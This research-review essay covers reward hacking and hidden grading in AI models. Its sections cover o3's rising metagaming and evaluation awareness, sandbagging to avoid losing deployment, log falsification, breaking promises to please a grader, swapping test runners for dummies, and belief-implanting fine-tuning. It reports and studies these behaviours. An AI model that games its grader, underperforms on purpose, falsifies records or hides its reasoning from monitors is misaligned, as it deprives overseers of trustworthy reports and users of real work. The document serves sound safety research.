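| Russian text conversion | 100% | 97% | 3 | Copied the public answers |

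The text-conversion program came from copying answers and the SQL database did not, yet the database's gap is more than 20 times as large.

### Why the capability trends differ

Stronger models had smaller gaps on SpecBench but higher exploitation rates in the study by Chen and colleagues. Both findings can be true because the gap includes honest failures, while the exploitation rate counts only runs in which a judge found a shortcut.

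Suppose that an agent exploits the visible tests in a share $h$ of its runs. Let $E$ be the average gap in those runs and $F$ the average gap in its honest runs. Its overall average gap is then

$$hE + (1-h)F.$$

In a hypothetical example, a weak model exploits the tests in 2% of runs and a strong model in 10%. Exploits produce a 90-point gap for both models. The weak model's honest programs have an average gap of 40 points because it struggles to combine features, while the strong model's average 10 points. The overall gap is therefore 41 points for the weak model and 18 for the strong model, even though the strong model exploits the tests five times as often.

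The tasks also give strong models different reasons to cheat. A capable agent can often pass SpecBench's visible tests honestly, and after that a shortcut would not raise its visible score. In the public-score study, honest work usually cannot produce a perfect score and the user keeps demanding improvement, so even a very capable agent may have no honest way to satisfy the user. In a preliminary experiment on census data, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 100% public accuracy in all ten runs by exploiting the answers, while their average private accuracy stayed near 81%.

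The effect of capability therefore depends on how hard the task is. Gabor and colleagues found that Anthropic's more capable reasoning models hacked less, but they warn that the hacking may have moved to tasks harder than those in their benchmark. Thaman found some support for this, as models with almost no exploits on standard tasks exploited harder versions more often.

### What a held-out score can detect

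A held-out score can show that a program works less well than its visible score suggests, at least for the uses the held-out tests cover. It is good at exposing programs that memorised the visible tests, such as Codex's lookup table. To find out why a program failed, a researcher also needs to examine the code and, where possible, the agent's actions. A gap of zero between the visible and held-out scores can also be ambiguous. The program may be correct, it may have copied correct answers, or it may fail every test in both suites. Some of the C compilers in SpecBench had no gap because they didn't work at all.

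Like ImpossibleBench, these benchmarks tested finished models, so they do not show whether training with hidden grading changes an agent's disposition. If Zhao and colleagues had used the held-out score to choose between Codex's two compilers, they would have kept the genuine one. But the model that wrote the lookup table would have been the same, and could have written another for the next task.

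When Thaman removed the grader's answer file from the log-search task, the same agent solved it honestly without further training, so only its opportunities had changed. To detect a lasting change, a researcher could train one copy of a model on hidden tests and another on visible ones, then give both copies new tasks where they could read the tests and benefit from cheating. If the copy trained on hidden tests cheated less, even on problems it could not solve honestly, that would be evidence that training had changed its disposition.

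## An OpenAI training run in which the model learned to reason about its grader

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined what training itself changes. They compared checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a stretch of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its capabilities and came before any safety training. As training went on, o3 increasingly used its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, to consider how its work would be scored.

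### Metagaming and evaluation awareness

Metagaming is reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario in the prompt. The term comes from tabletop games, where a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move inside it. An agent asked only to fix a bug is metagaming if it wonders what a grading script will run, but not if it thinks about a colleague's code review that the prompt said would happen.

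Evaluation awareness is narrower than metagaming. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are mainly concerned with awareness of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in a test, in training or in real use. A model that follows an instruction only because a monitor might catch a violation is metagaming, even when it is working for a real user. A model can also be wrong about the grader. It may recognise an alignment test but think the test rewards obeying a dangerous instruction when it does not.

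An attempt to steer the model gave another reason to distinguish the two ideas. In a footnote on OpenAI's research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe altering o3's internal activations along a direction meant to separate "evaluation" from "deployment". If misbehaviour depended on whether the model classified its situation as evaluation or deployment, steering in opposite directions should have had opposite effects on it. The results were mixed, and on some tests steering in either direction removed the misaligned actions.

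In the Impossible Coding Task, metagaming comes closest to concealed grading. The agent receives a software issue it cannot resolve, and the researchers check whether it submits a change and falsely claims to have resolved the issue. In one run, a late o3 checkpoint's reasoning covered "if there could be hidden tests not visible" and whether those tests would catch its way around the requirements. This is written grader inference, a rough verbal version of the estimate in the economic example, where the agent compared the probability of each check with the cost of preparing for it.

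### How the reasoning changed during training

The model said it was in an alignment evaluation in 2% of samples from such evaluations at the start of the run and in 20.6% by the end, though the training included no alignment environments. On capability evaluations, which were OpenAI's internal sets of hard engineering problems, the rate stayed at zero. If the model had simply picked up a habit of saying this, it would probably have said it there too. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of evaluation.

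Longer reasoning could produce the same trend, since a model that writes more has more chances to mention a grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya checked this with the Log Falsification test, in which the agent has recorded values above a required threshold and is under pressure to alter the log. The share of samples with metagaming rose steadily, while the length of reasoning per sample stayed about the same.

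When researchers asked o3 afterwards whether a transcript came from an evaluation or from real use, its answers did not improve significantly over the same period. OpenAI's version of the study suggests that training made the model more inclined to think about its grader without making it much better at recognising tests. An inclination to think about a grader is not yet a disposition to game it.

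The reasoning also responded to incentives. In a test called Sandbagging QA, the prompt tells the model that it is being evaluated and that scoring above a certain threshold will block its deployment, which gives it a reason to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. In a second version, scoring below the threshold blocks deployment instead. Schoen and Nitishinskaya tried many definitions of evaluation awareness and found that it rose significantly over training only in the first version, whereas a fixed verbal habit would have risen in both.

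As training progressed, the model searched its environment more often for a grader that it assumed was there.

Throughout this stretch of o3's training, the rate of successful reward hacking that the researchers observed stayed very low, yet the model's reasoning about its grader grew. This complicates the case for concealment, which depends on stopping hacks from earning reward. Reasoning about the grader can earn reward without a hack. For example, an agent that expects a hidden test of leap years may take care to handle them correctly. Hiding the tests might even make such guesses more useful, because the agent can no longer look the tests up. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had no matching run with open grading, so their results can't show whether concealment increased metagaming, reduced it or had no effect.

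### What changed before release

OpenAI then gave o3 alignment training before deploying it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the deployed model with a checkpoint from late in capabilities training.

| Test | Behaviour | Late checkpoint | Deployed o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible Coding Task | Metagaming | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Sandbagging QA | Metagaming | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Sandbagging QA | Misaligned actions | 1.7% | 10.8% |
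| Log Falsification | Metagaming | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Log Falsification | Misaligned actions | 95.2% | 0.7% |

On the Impossible Coding Task, metagaming barely fell. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that a model can get through alignment training by reasoning about what is rewarded. When it guesses wrong and loses reward, adjusting the guess may be easier than adopting the motive its developers intended. On Sandbagging QA, both metagaming and misaligned actions became more common, and the deployed model's underperformance seemed to come at least partly from concern about losing deployment or capabilities.

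The Log Falsification result looks like a success, but it has two possible explanations. Let $m$ be the share of samples in which the model thinks about its grader, and let $v$ be the chance that it writes the thought down when it has one. A judge reading the chain of thought can detect metagaming in at most a share

$$m \times v$$

of the samples. The observed share fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, a factor of about 20. Later training could have produced that drop by making the model think about graders a twentieth as often. It could equally have left the thinking alone and made the model a twentieth as likely to write it down, or reduced both by a factor of about 4.5.

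The drop in misaligned actions doesn't show whether the model came to value accurate records or silently worked out that its grader rewards them, since it would leave the log alone in either case. Schoen and Nitishinskaya accept that either explanation could be true and say they are working on ways to tell them apart.

On two other tests, the Impossible Coding Task and Sandbagging QA, deployed o3 still wrote about oversight in more than half of the samples. The later training therefore did not remove metagaming across settings or teach the model to stop writing about it across settings. Whichever it did on Log Falsification, the effect was limited to similar settings.

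A footnote in OpenAI's version adds that reasoning about the reward process also increased when models were given more capabilities training after safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya did not investigate this further. Safety training may have left the tendency in place, but capabilities training could just as well have taught it again.

### A reward hint against a direct instruction

The alignment tests are elaborate, and a model can spend pages reasoning about whether the situation is real. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much simpler test of the same o3 checkpoints. The prompt specifies whether the model should output an odd or even number, but also contains a hint that the grader rewards the other kind. The researchers defined the gaming rate as the share of responses that followed the hint. The late checkpoint had a higher gaming rate than both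 the early checkpoint and the production version of o3.

To check whether the model followed the hint only because it was so conspicuous, the researchers renamed the field containing it. Over training, the model increasingly followed the hint when the field was called "score" or "grade", but it did not when the name suggested something to avoid, such as "cost" or "loss". Rewording the instructions changed the gaming rate a great deal, but the late checkpoint still had the highest rate under each wording. It even followed a hint written in Brainfuck, an almost unreadable programming language, after decoding the whole message in its chain of thought.

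A model could also have misunderstood which answer the user wanted. So the researchers added increasingly emphatic statements that they did not want the model to use the hint and that using it would be misaligned. The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint.

They then threatened the model with checks. In one version of the prompt, they told it that a given percentage of responses would be audited for compliance with the user's instructions. The gaming rate varied somewhat with the percentage, but the late checkpoint still gamed when an audit was almost certain. In another version, they told the model that a human would read the reasoning behind any response that broke the instructions, and the rate still did not fall to zero. In some of these runs, the model argued that the dataset was too large for anyone to review and that the warning was probably a bluff.

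These results expose a weakness in the economic case for secrecy. In the economic model by Ederer and colleagues, the employer can rely on the worker to believe the stated odds. A developer who announces hidden checks can't rely on this, because an AI model can reason itself out of believing in them. Repeated training would correct the mistake if the checks took place and affected the reward, but a warning in a prompt alone would not.

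The toy environment is also limited as evidence, because a prompt about odd and even numbers involves no user with a real need, and the researchers caution against assuming that the model takes each added statement at face value. They measured something closer to a bias towards one reading of an ambiguous prompt, and how that bias shifted between checkpoints.

In the discussion below the post, readers debated why production o3 gamed less. One commenter doubted that it had merely become better at hiding its gaming, because OpenAI had probably not trained on anything like this environment. To this commenter, the improvement seemed to have carried over from other training for mostly the right reasons. One of the researchers replied that production o3 still reward hacks, and that its behaviour depends partly on recognising alignment tests. He was willing to bet that the same was true in the toy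 environment, where o3 often writes at length about being tested, but he had not yet run the experiment to check this. Another reader asked whether safety training undoes the drive towards reward or only masks it. The researcher called that the biggest open question and said only that the drive was "definitely not completely undone".

### What written reasoning can establish

A chain of thought that mentions hidden tests is direct evidence that the model can reason about them. It is weaker evidence of how often the model does so, or of whether the reasoning changed its behavior.

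Counting is difficult because another language model labels the samples and can misread them. Late in training, o3 used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was overseeing it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to read many transcripts by hand to notice these terms. The model also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, for various things related to testing and deception. In the five tests the researchers examined most closely, it used "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

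Linking the model's reasoning to its actions is even harder. Metagaming accompanied both good and bad behaviour. On a test in which the model answers a survey for a safety board, its reasoning about reward became more elaborate, while its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. Højmark and colleagues later ran their own tests on two o3 checkpoints. The models wrote about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so at least some of those actions came with no written mention of a grader.

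It is only partly clear how far the findings apply beyond o3. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that verbalised metagaming also rose during more recent training runs. When OpenAI measured it in GPT-5.6 Sol, the overall rate appeared to rise slightly during training, with large differences between datasets. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report that early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and shaped their answers accordingly. The behaviour is therefore not limited to one company, although the detailed before-and-after comparison covers only one model line.

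Metagaming appears to be rare in ordinary use. In samples of real traffic, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found it in about 0.01% of internal Codex conversations and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies, after people confirmed the flagged cases. The two samples came from different models, so the rates aren't comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol also showed very little metagaming when OpenAI simulated deployment, but much more on impossible coding tasks. These figures are reassuring about everyday use, but they are weaker evidence about training, where guessing what the grader wants competes with doing the task. They also count only the metagaming that the models wrote down.

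### Shorter reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

The value of this evidence depends on models continuing to write down what they think. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists a decline in monitorability among the main facts about the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Monitorability is the extent to which an observer can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes and does.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline in the chain of thought to length. Astra writes less than GPT-5.6 Sol before acting, and more often writes nothing or almost nothing. Most of the gap between the two models closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of similar length. Among the shorter ones, impossible coding tasks were an exception. Astra tended to describe a workaround that cheats the tests as ordinary code organisation, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol wrote more openly that it was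 bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does not regard this as proof of deliberate concealment and attributes most of the difference to how the monitor judged borderline cases.

Astra can also control what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI gave models instructions about the chain of thought itself, such as avoiding certain words or alternating capital and small letters. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1% and GPT-5.5 only 1.7%. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. This control increased during reinforcement learning, though OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct grading pressure on the chain of thought. Penalizing the chain of thought is a separate risk, but developers may lose some of the evidence it provides even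 if they never penalize it.

The findings about evasion come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no sign that the model could hide the reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text, so a task that requires written reasoning should still leave a trace. Astra also broke fewer safety and security restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests overall. However, a model may not need to write much to guess what a hidden test checks. Guessing that a test writer will reuse the date from the issue takes a single step, and Astra can do far more than earlier models without writing anything first.

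Apollo Research found that Astra's outputs still mentioned being in an evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, given this awareness and the short time available for testing. OpenAI also reports that verbalised metagaming rose slightly during Astra's training, with differences between datasets. Training may also have changed how often Astra writes such reasoning down, so a small rise in verbalised metagaming could accompany a larger rise in metagaming overall.

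OpenAI says the decline makes it important to develop ways of auditing models that go beyond the chain of thought. One such method is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes too, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3.

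## Changing a model's beliefs about the grader to test for reward-seeking

A researcher can test whether a model is working for its user or for its grader by making it believe that the two want different things. The simplest way is to say so in the prompt, but capable models can recognise such a prompt as a test. In one transcript from Højmark and colleagues, a model took a stated grader preference for a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership instead. In another, a model chose what users preferred because it expected graders to reward that choice, so its answer alone would have made it look loyal to users.

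The researchers therefore changed what the model believed before it saw the task. Their method, contrastive synthetic-document fine-tuning, trains two copies of a model on separate sets of invented documents that imply opposite grader preferences. The researchers then give both copies the same task and compare the copies' behavior.

### Implanting a belief

Synthetic-document fine-tuning continues a model's training on documents that take some false claim for granted, so that the model comes to treat the claim as background knowledge. Højmark and colleagues began by describing a fictional world. In one such world, the automatic grader that scores code during RLVR gives higher marks for list comprehensions, which build a list in a single expression, than for explicit loops:

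```python
squares = [n * n for n in numbers]

squares = []
for n in numbers:
    squares.append(n * n)
```

Another language model extracted the facts from each description and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, including blog posts, internal memos, news articles and academic papers. The researchers then trained the model to predict this text, as in ordinary pre-training. The documents described what each party preferred but included no examples of an AI model acting on those preferences, because the model might have copied that behaviour regardless of who preferred it.

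The two pieces of code above do the same thing, so a user has no strong reason to prefer either. The researchers chose two more features for the same reason: whether code uses single or double quotation marks, and whether it recovers from an error or stops at once.

Each copy learned the preferences of two opposing parties from equal amounts of text about each. One party was the grader, and the other was the worldwide community of coding assistant users, OpenAI's leadership, or a fictional EU law on code clarity. The law served as a control because the researchers expected it to have the least influence on a model writing code.

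### Why one belief is not enough

A model that learned only that the grader rewards comprehensions might write more of them because it inferred that users like them too, or because it had read thousands of documents about them.

Højmark and colleagues call the inference about users "belief transfer", and it spoiled their early experiments. They trained several models to please a known party, then taught each model one party's preference. The models changed their behaviour by roughly the same amount whichever party held the preference. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that EU law favoured comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law and started writing comprehensions.

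Setting two parties against each other removes this ambiguity. Let $f$ be a feature such as comprehensions and $\neg f$ its opposite. One copy of the model learns that the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers $\neg f$, while the second copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is the share of a copy's programs that contain $f$, then

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

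The rates in this table are invented.

| Model | Comprehensions when the grader wants them and users want loops | Comprehensions when users want them and the grader wants loops | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 80% | 30% | +50 points |
| Follows users | 35% | 75% | −40 points |
| Ignores both | 60% | 60% | 0 |

Both copies have read about comprehensions equally often, so any effect of familiarity should raise both rates and largely cancel out in the gap between them. A gap of zero is harder to interpret because the model may care about neither party, care about both equally, or not have remembered the documents while it was working.

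Raw gaps can also mislead when a model nearly always uses a feature. If one copy writes comprehensions 99% of the time and the other 95%, the gap is only four points. But the odds of a comprehension have risen from 19 to 1 to 99 to 1, a factor of about five, and a rise from 30% to 70% multiplies the odds by about the same factor. To average over features and tasks, the researchers therefore use

$$\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2},$$

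where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two rates in the grader gap. Both of these examples give about 1.7.

The researchers checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each trained to please a different party. On short Python problems, the gaps pointed to the right party every time. For example, the version trained to please graders favoured them over users by 81 points on comprehensions. But on three other coding evaluations, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already leaned that way, and the training had moved it towards users without fully reversing the lean. The method therefore seems better at showing how a model has changed than at ranking which parties it most tries to please. Some documents may also be more believable than others, which could bias a single measurement but can't explain a difference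 between two checkpoints when both are given the same documents.

### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, the same run in which Schoen and Nitishinskaya had found that the model wrote more and more about its graders. Each checkpoint needed 36 fine-tuned copies to cover three style features, six pairs of parties and two directions, for a total of 144.

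On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints favored the grader more strongly, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those three, the gap stayed near zero and changed comparatively little. Training had therefore increased the grader's influence relative to the others.

The gap might grow at later checkpoints because the model remembers the documents better, which would magnify an existing lean towards the grader but would not create one. The researchers found that neither this nor longer reasoning adequately explained the growth. The growth was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise, but smaller and less certain on programming exercises from an established benchmark and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma. The models may be less inclined to seek reward on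 those last two sets of tasks, or they may recall the documents less often.

A model must recall both preferences to face a conflict between them. In one transcript, a late checkpoint recalled that graders liked single quotation marks but not that OpenAI's leadership wanted double ones, and it used single marks throughout. A model in that position could still assume that the leadership shared the graders' preference, an assumption the contrast was meant to rule out.

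The next experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. In Broken Promises Coding, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish the task. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty | Gap |
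|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the model's belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. On Log Falsification, where the model is under pressure to alter a record, the gap was also small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

The late checkpoint's 87% is close to its rate before it learned from the documents. The 9% is more revealing because that copy kept its promise in nearly every run, even though its documents said the leadership wanted the task completed at any cost. A developer who saw only those runs would have thought the model honest. The difference between the rates is more reliable than the rates, since reading so much about honesty may make a model more honest regardless of who is said to value it. The early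 checkpoint broke its promise much less often than usual under both beliefs.

None of these checkpoints had received safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The released model gpt-oss-120b gives a little evidence about finished models, because it already favoured the grader by an average of 33 points on comprehensions before anyone trained it to hack. The evidence of growth comes from a single training run.

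Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so if a new model showed no gap, flawed documents could be the reason. Fine-tuning may also change more than the intended belief, and the researchers did not compare the models broadly before and after. Most of their tasks were short, and in longer, more complicated ones a model may fail to use an implanted fact that it can state when asked. More capable models might also notice that a belief was implanted and hide the behaviour that the belief would otherwise have produced.

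### Acting on a grader the task never mentions

In the promise experiment, the task did not specify whether the grader preferred honesty or completion. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as a vivid example, the late checkpoint remembered that OpenAI's leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure, and wondered whether the task was testing that rule. It then reasoned that a grader would run the unit tests, which would fail if it kept its word, so it should finish the task. It promised not to use the tool but used it anyway.

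Concealed grading controls what the model can see while it works, but this model already held implanted beliefs about the grader when it started. Those beliefs changed what it did, even though they were false and sometimes odd. Ordinary training can also teach a model such beliefs, and a model has probably read public accounts of how companies grade code.

Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from Anthropic that does not depend on synthetic documents. Claude Fable 5's internal activations differed between training environments that were easier to hack and those that were harder. When Anthropic steered the model away from its internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. So the model had been earning some of its reward by taking the grader into account.

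### Whether hacking becomes a general disposition

A model that has learned to cheat in one kind of task may have learned only a few tricks, or it may have learned to care about the score. Højmark and colleagues tested this on two open-weight models that had learned to alter test files when Redwood Research trained them by RLVR on coding tasks. The average grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points for the version of gpt-oss-120b trained to hack and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood had separately formed the impression that the training affected gpt-oss-120b more deeply. The invented documents also described OpenAI's graders and leadership, which may have less effect on Kimi because another company made it.

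The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the researchers infer that the hackers had acquired a broad tendency to satisfy the grader, because a narrow habit of editing tests would not lead a model to change how it writes lists.

Joey Yudelson and Vladimir Ivanov reached a different view in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They too trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 to hack coding tasks, and these may be the same models that Højmark and colleagues tested, though neither group says so. Yudelson and Ivanov designed one set of tasks so that no single hack would work on all of them, but gpt-oss-120b learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. In a new task about acquiring extra processors to speed up a calculation, it worked out answers before the timer started, a hack the researchers had not expected.

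In other new settings, the models barely tried to exploit the reward. In a maze task, the model could find the file containing the reward function. It seldom looked, but the few times it found the file, it successfully exploited the flaw. Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of hacks and a slight preference for using them. They argue that a general drive for reward would have produced more even gains across the settings where the reward could be gamed. They also suggest reasons to expect a stronger drive from other training runs. Almost all their tasks involved software engineering, the training may have been too short or too uniform, and a small length penalty may have discouraged the models from exploring.

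The two conclusions may be compatible, because the experiments required different things of the model. In the style test, the model already had a belief about what the grader wanted, and complying took no effort. In the maze, it had to search for the reward function before it could exploit it. A model may prefer what the grader rewards and still not work hard to discover what that is. If so, hiding the checks would stop it from gaming requirements it can't easily guess, but not the ones it already believes graders reward.

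*Investigating reward hacking*, by the research group EleutherAI, separates the ability to hack from the inclination to do it. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable flaw in their graders. Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, during reinforcement learning unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. The group then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

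After seeing the same examples of hacks, two models with similar ability differed at least fivefold in how often they cheated unprompted. The comparison covers few models, and models may learn different things from examples of hacks than from rewards for hacking. But such differences could mislead developers who experiment with hidden tests. A developer who trained Qwen 3 with hidden tests and saw little hacking might credit the concealment, when the model might have hacked just as little with visible tests.

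A general drive to seek reward may also need varied training. A trick that fools one grader works only on similar graders, while working out what the grader rewards can help on almost any task. *Physics of RL* explores this with a mathematical toy model, in which more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. With enough diversity, reasoning about reward dominates by the end of training even if it was very rare at the start. This is a hypothesis about real models, but it would help explain why OpenAI's large training run increased reward-seeking while a narrower one mostly taught tricks.

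### Reflexes and the flexible pursuit of reward

Nostalgebraist similarly distinguishes trained reflexes, which persist despite new evidence, from the flexible pursuit of reward. His example of a reflex is Claude Fable 5's habits of style, which he suspects it learned because they scored well with the language models that judged its writing. If a user objects, Fable can explain accurately why a phrase doesn't work on that user, and then it uses the phrase again. He also imagines a model whose training environments all had the same security hole. In ordinary use, it might begin every session with a command that once exploited the hole and now does nothing.

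He thinks the recent incidents in which agents broke into real systems look quite different from the faults he sees in everyday use. Those agents tried an exploit, saw it fail and used what they had learned to choose another. He thinks this is because models pursue reward flexibly when a task looks as if someone will grade it, whereas the everyday faults are mostly reflexes.

Schoen, who worked on both the metagaming study and the belief-change experiments, replied that the evidence increasingly contradicts the idea that the leftover effects of training are just miscellaneous habits. He cited the belief-change results as a more rigorous demonstration that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants. He also thought nostalgebraist gave too much weight to his own experience. Sol's skill at open-ended software design had suggested to nostalgebraist that abilities learned on gradable tasks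 can carry over without the cheating, but Schoen pointed out that companies commonly have other models grade such work against written rubrics, so the skill may have come from direct training.

Nostalgebraist answered that he already accepted the belief-change results and that his claim was about when the behaviour appears. Schoen found this claim more reasonable, but weaker than what the essay had implied. They still disagreed, mainly about how common reward-seeking is in ordinary use. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as a property of a model in a given range of situations, so a model can seek reward in some situations and not others. But they measured it only in coding and alignment tests, so their results can't show how far it extends into everyday requests.

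Another reader suggested that the length of a run might matter more than whether it looks graded. In both training tasks and autonomous projects, a model works alone for long stretches, while in most everyday coding a person corrects it often. In that reader's experience, models left to work until hundreds of tests passed sometimes disabled a few tests and hard-coded the answers to others.

These views lead to different predictions about hidden tests. Suppose a model has learned to fix only the example in a bug report, as when it writes a one-line program that rejects 31 February. If this is a reflex, the model will fail a hidden test for 31 April, and training will weaken the habit as long as some other attempt passes. A model that pursues reward flexibly can also learn from such failures to expect tests of short months, so it may handle those dates and still leave out the changelog. A model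 that pursues reward only when a task looks graded may do all the work for a user who asks casually, but aim for the likely tests when the request resembles a benchmark. Hiding the tests would leave most of that resemblance in place.

Nostalgebraist has informal evidence that the way criteria are presented to a model affects its results. When he gave a model a numerical score to improve, it found shallow ways to raise the number. The results were closer to what he wanted when he gave it the same criteria to read and asked it to use its own judgement. He hasn't tested this systematically, and he changed the model's instructions as well as removing the score.

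A reward-seeker is harder to predict when it sees no sign of a grader. Alex Meinke, who supervised the belief-change experiments, thinks it might behave very badly. It might also behave perfectly well if it based its actions on what a good reward model would reward in that situation.

The grader gap could help show what hiding tests does during training. A developer could train one version of a model with visible tests and another with hidden tests, then implant the same pairs of beliefs in both and compare their gaps. If hiding the tests removes a habit of copying them but leaves the pursuit of reward intact, the version trained with hidden tests should hack less but have a similar gap. If hiding them makes the model better at guessing what the grader rewards and acting on it, the gap should be larger. A smaller gap, on everyday requests as well as on tasks that look like tests, would be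 evidence that hiding the tests had weakened the pursuit of reward.

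## Training with graders that are hidden, randomised or hard to guess

Training might weaken an agent's pursuit of reward if guessing the grading criteria no longer helped it get reward. The commenter on nostalgebraist's essay mentioned in the first section thinks that complex graders and realistic prompts can make serving the user easier than guessing the reward. They suspect that most of coding agents' normal, helpful behaviour already comes from this kind of reinforcement learning, with complex rubrics as graders and prompts such as one that begins in the middle of a real coding session.

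Whether this holds for a given task depends on how well each kind of work scores. Let $P_{\text{full}}$ be the chance that a complete, honest solution passes the hidden checks, and $P_{\text{guess}}$ the chance that a narrower solution built around a guess passes them. If complete work costs an extra $c$, in whatever the training penalises, it earns more when

$$P_{\text{full}} - P_{\text{guess}} > c.$$

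Making a grader harder to guess lowers $P_{\text{guess}}$, which favours the user. But it may also lower $P_{\text{full}}$, for instance if the grader checks things that nobody asked for.

### Hidden tests for every stated requirement

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) describe a training run in which narrow guesses should have scored badly. They work for Surge AI, which supplies training data, and trained an open-weight model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 of the company's tasks. In 1,000 tasks, the agent had to make a requested change to a real software project, and in the other 700 it had to produce a specific result on the command line. The agent saw a detailed specification but never the tests of the behaviour it was supposed to add.

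On the project tasks, the specification also listed what had to stay the same, and a second group of tests protected it. These tests came from the project's own suite and, in about half the tasks, also from hidden tests that the task's author had written. If $F_j$ is the result of the $j$th check of requested behaviour, between 0 and 1, and there are $N$ such checks, the reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{N}\displaystyle\sum_{j=1}^{N} F_j & \text{if every protected test passes} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

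An attempt that passed 3 of 12 checks therefore scored 0.25, while one that passed all 12 but broke one protected test scored 0.

Partial credit helps a model learn from hard tasks. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a group of eight attempts that each have a 10% chance of success will all get the same result 43% of the time, and the model learns nothing from them. Partial credit can still strongly discourage skipping a requirement, even though passing 11 checks out of 12 earns 0.92. Each attempt's advantage is calculated relative to the group's scores and their spread, so an attempt that misses one check when the other seven attempts satisfy everything gets the same advantage as if it had earned zero. The pressure to satisfy a check disappears only when all eight attempts miss it.

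The reward had no length penalty, and the training objective had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Both penalties can discourage thoroughness, so $c$ was probably small without them.

After about one pass through the tasks, Mehta and colleagues tested the model on six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Resolve issues in existing projects | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
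| DeepSWE | Add large new features | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Solve hard command-line tasks | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Solve harder, longer command-line tasks | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Solve a corrected version of the same set | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | Build complete systems over several hours | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

Each score for the trained model comes from a single run. The gains on SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-Marathon were not statistically significant on their own, but the results taken together are unlikely to be due to chance. Two of the benchmarks also used a harness (the software that supplies a model's tools and instructions) that the model had not been trained with.

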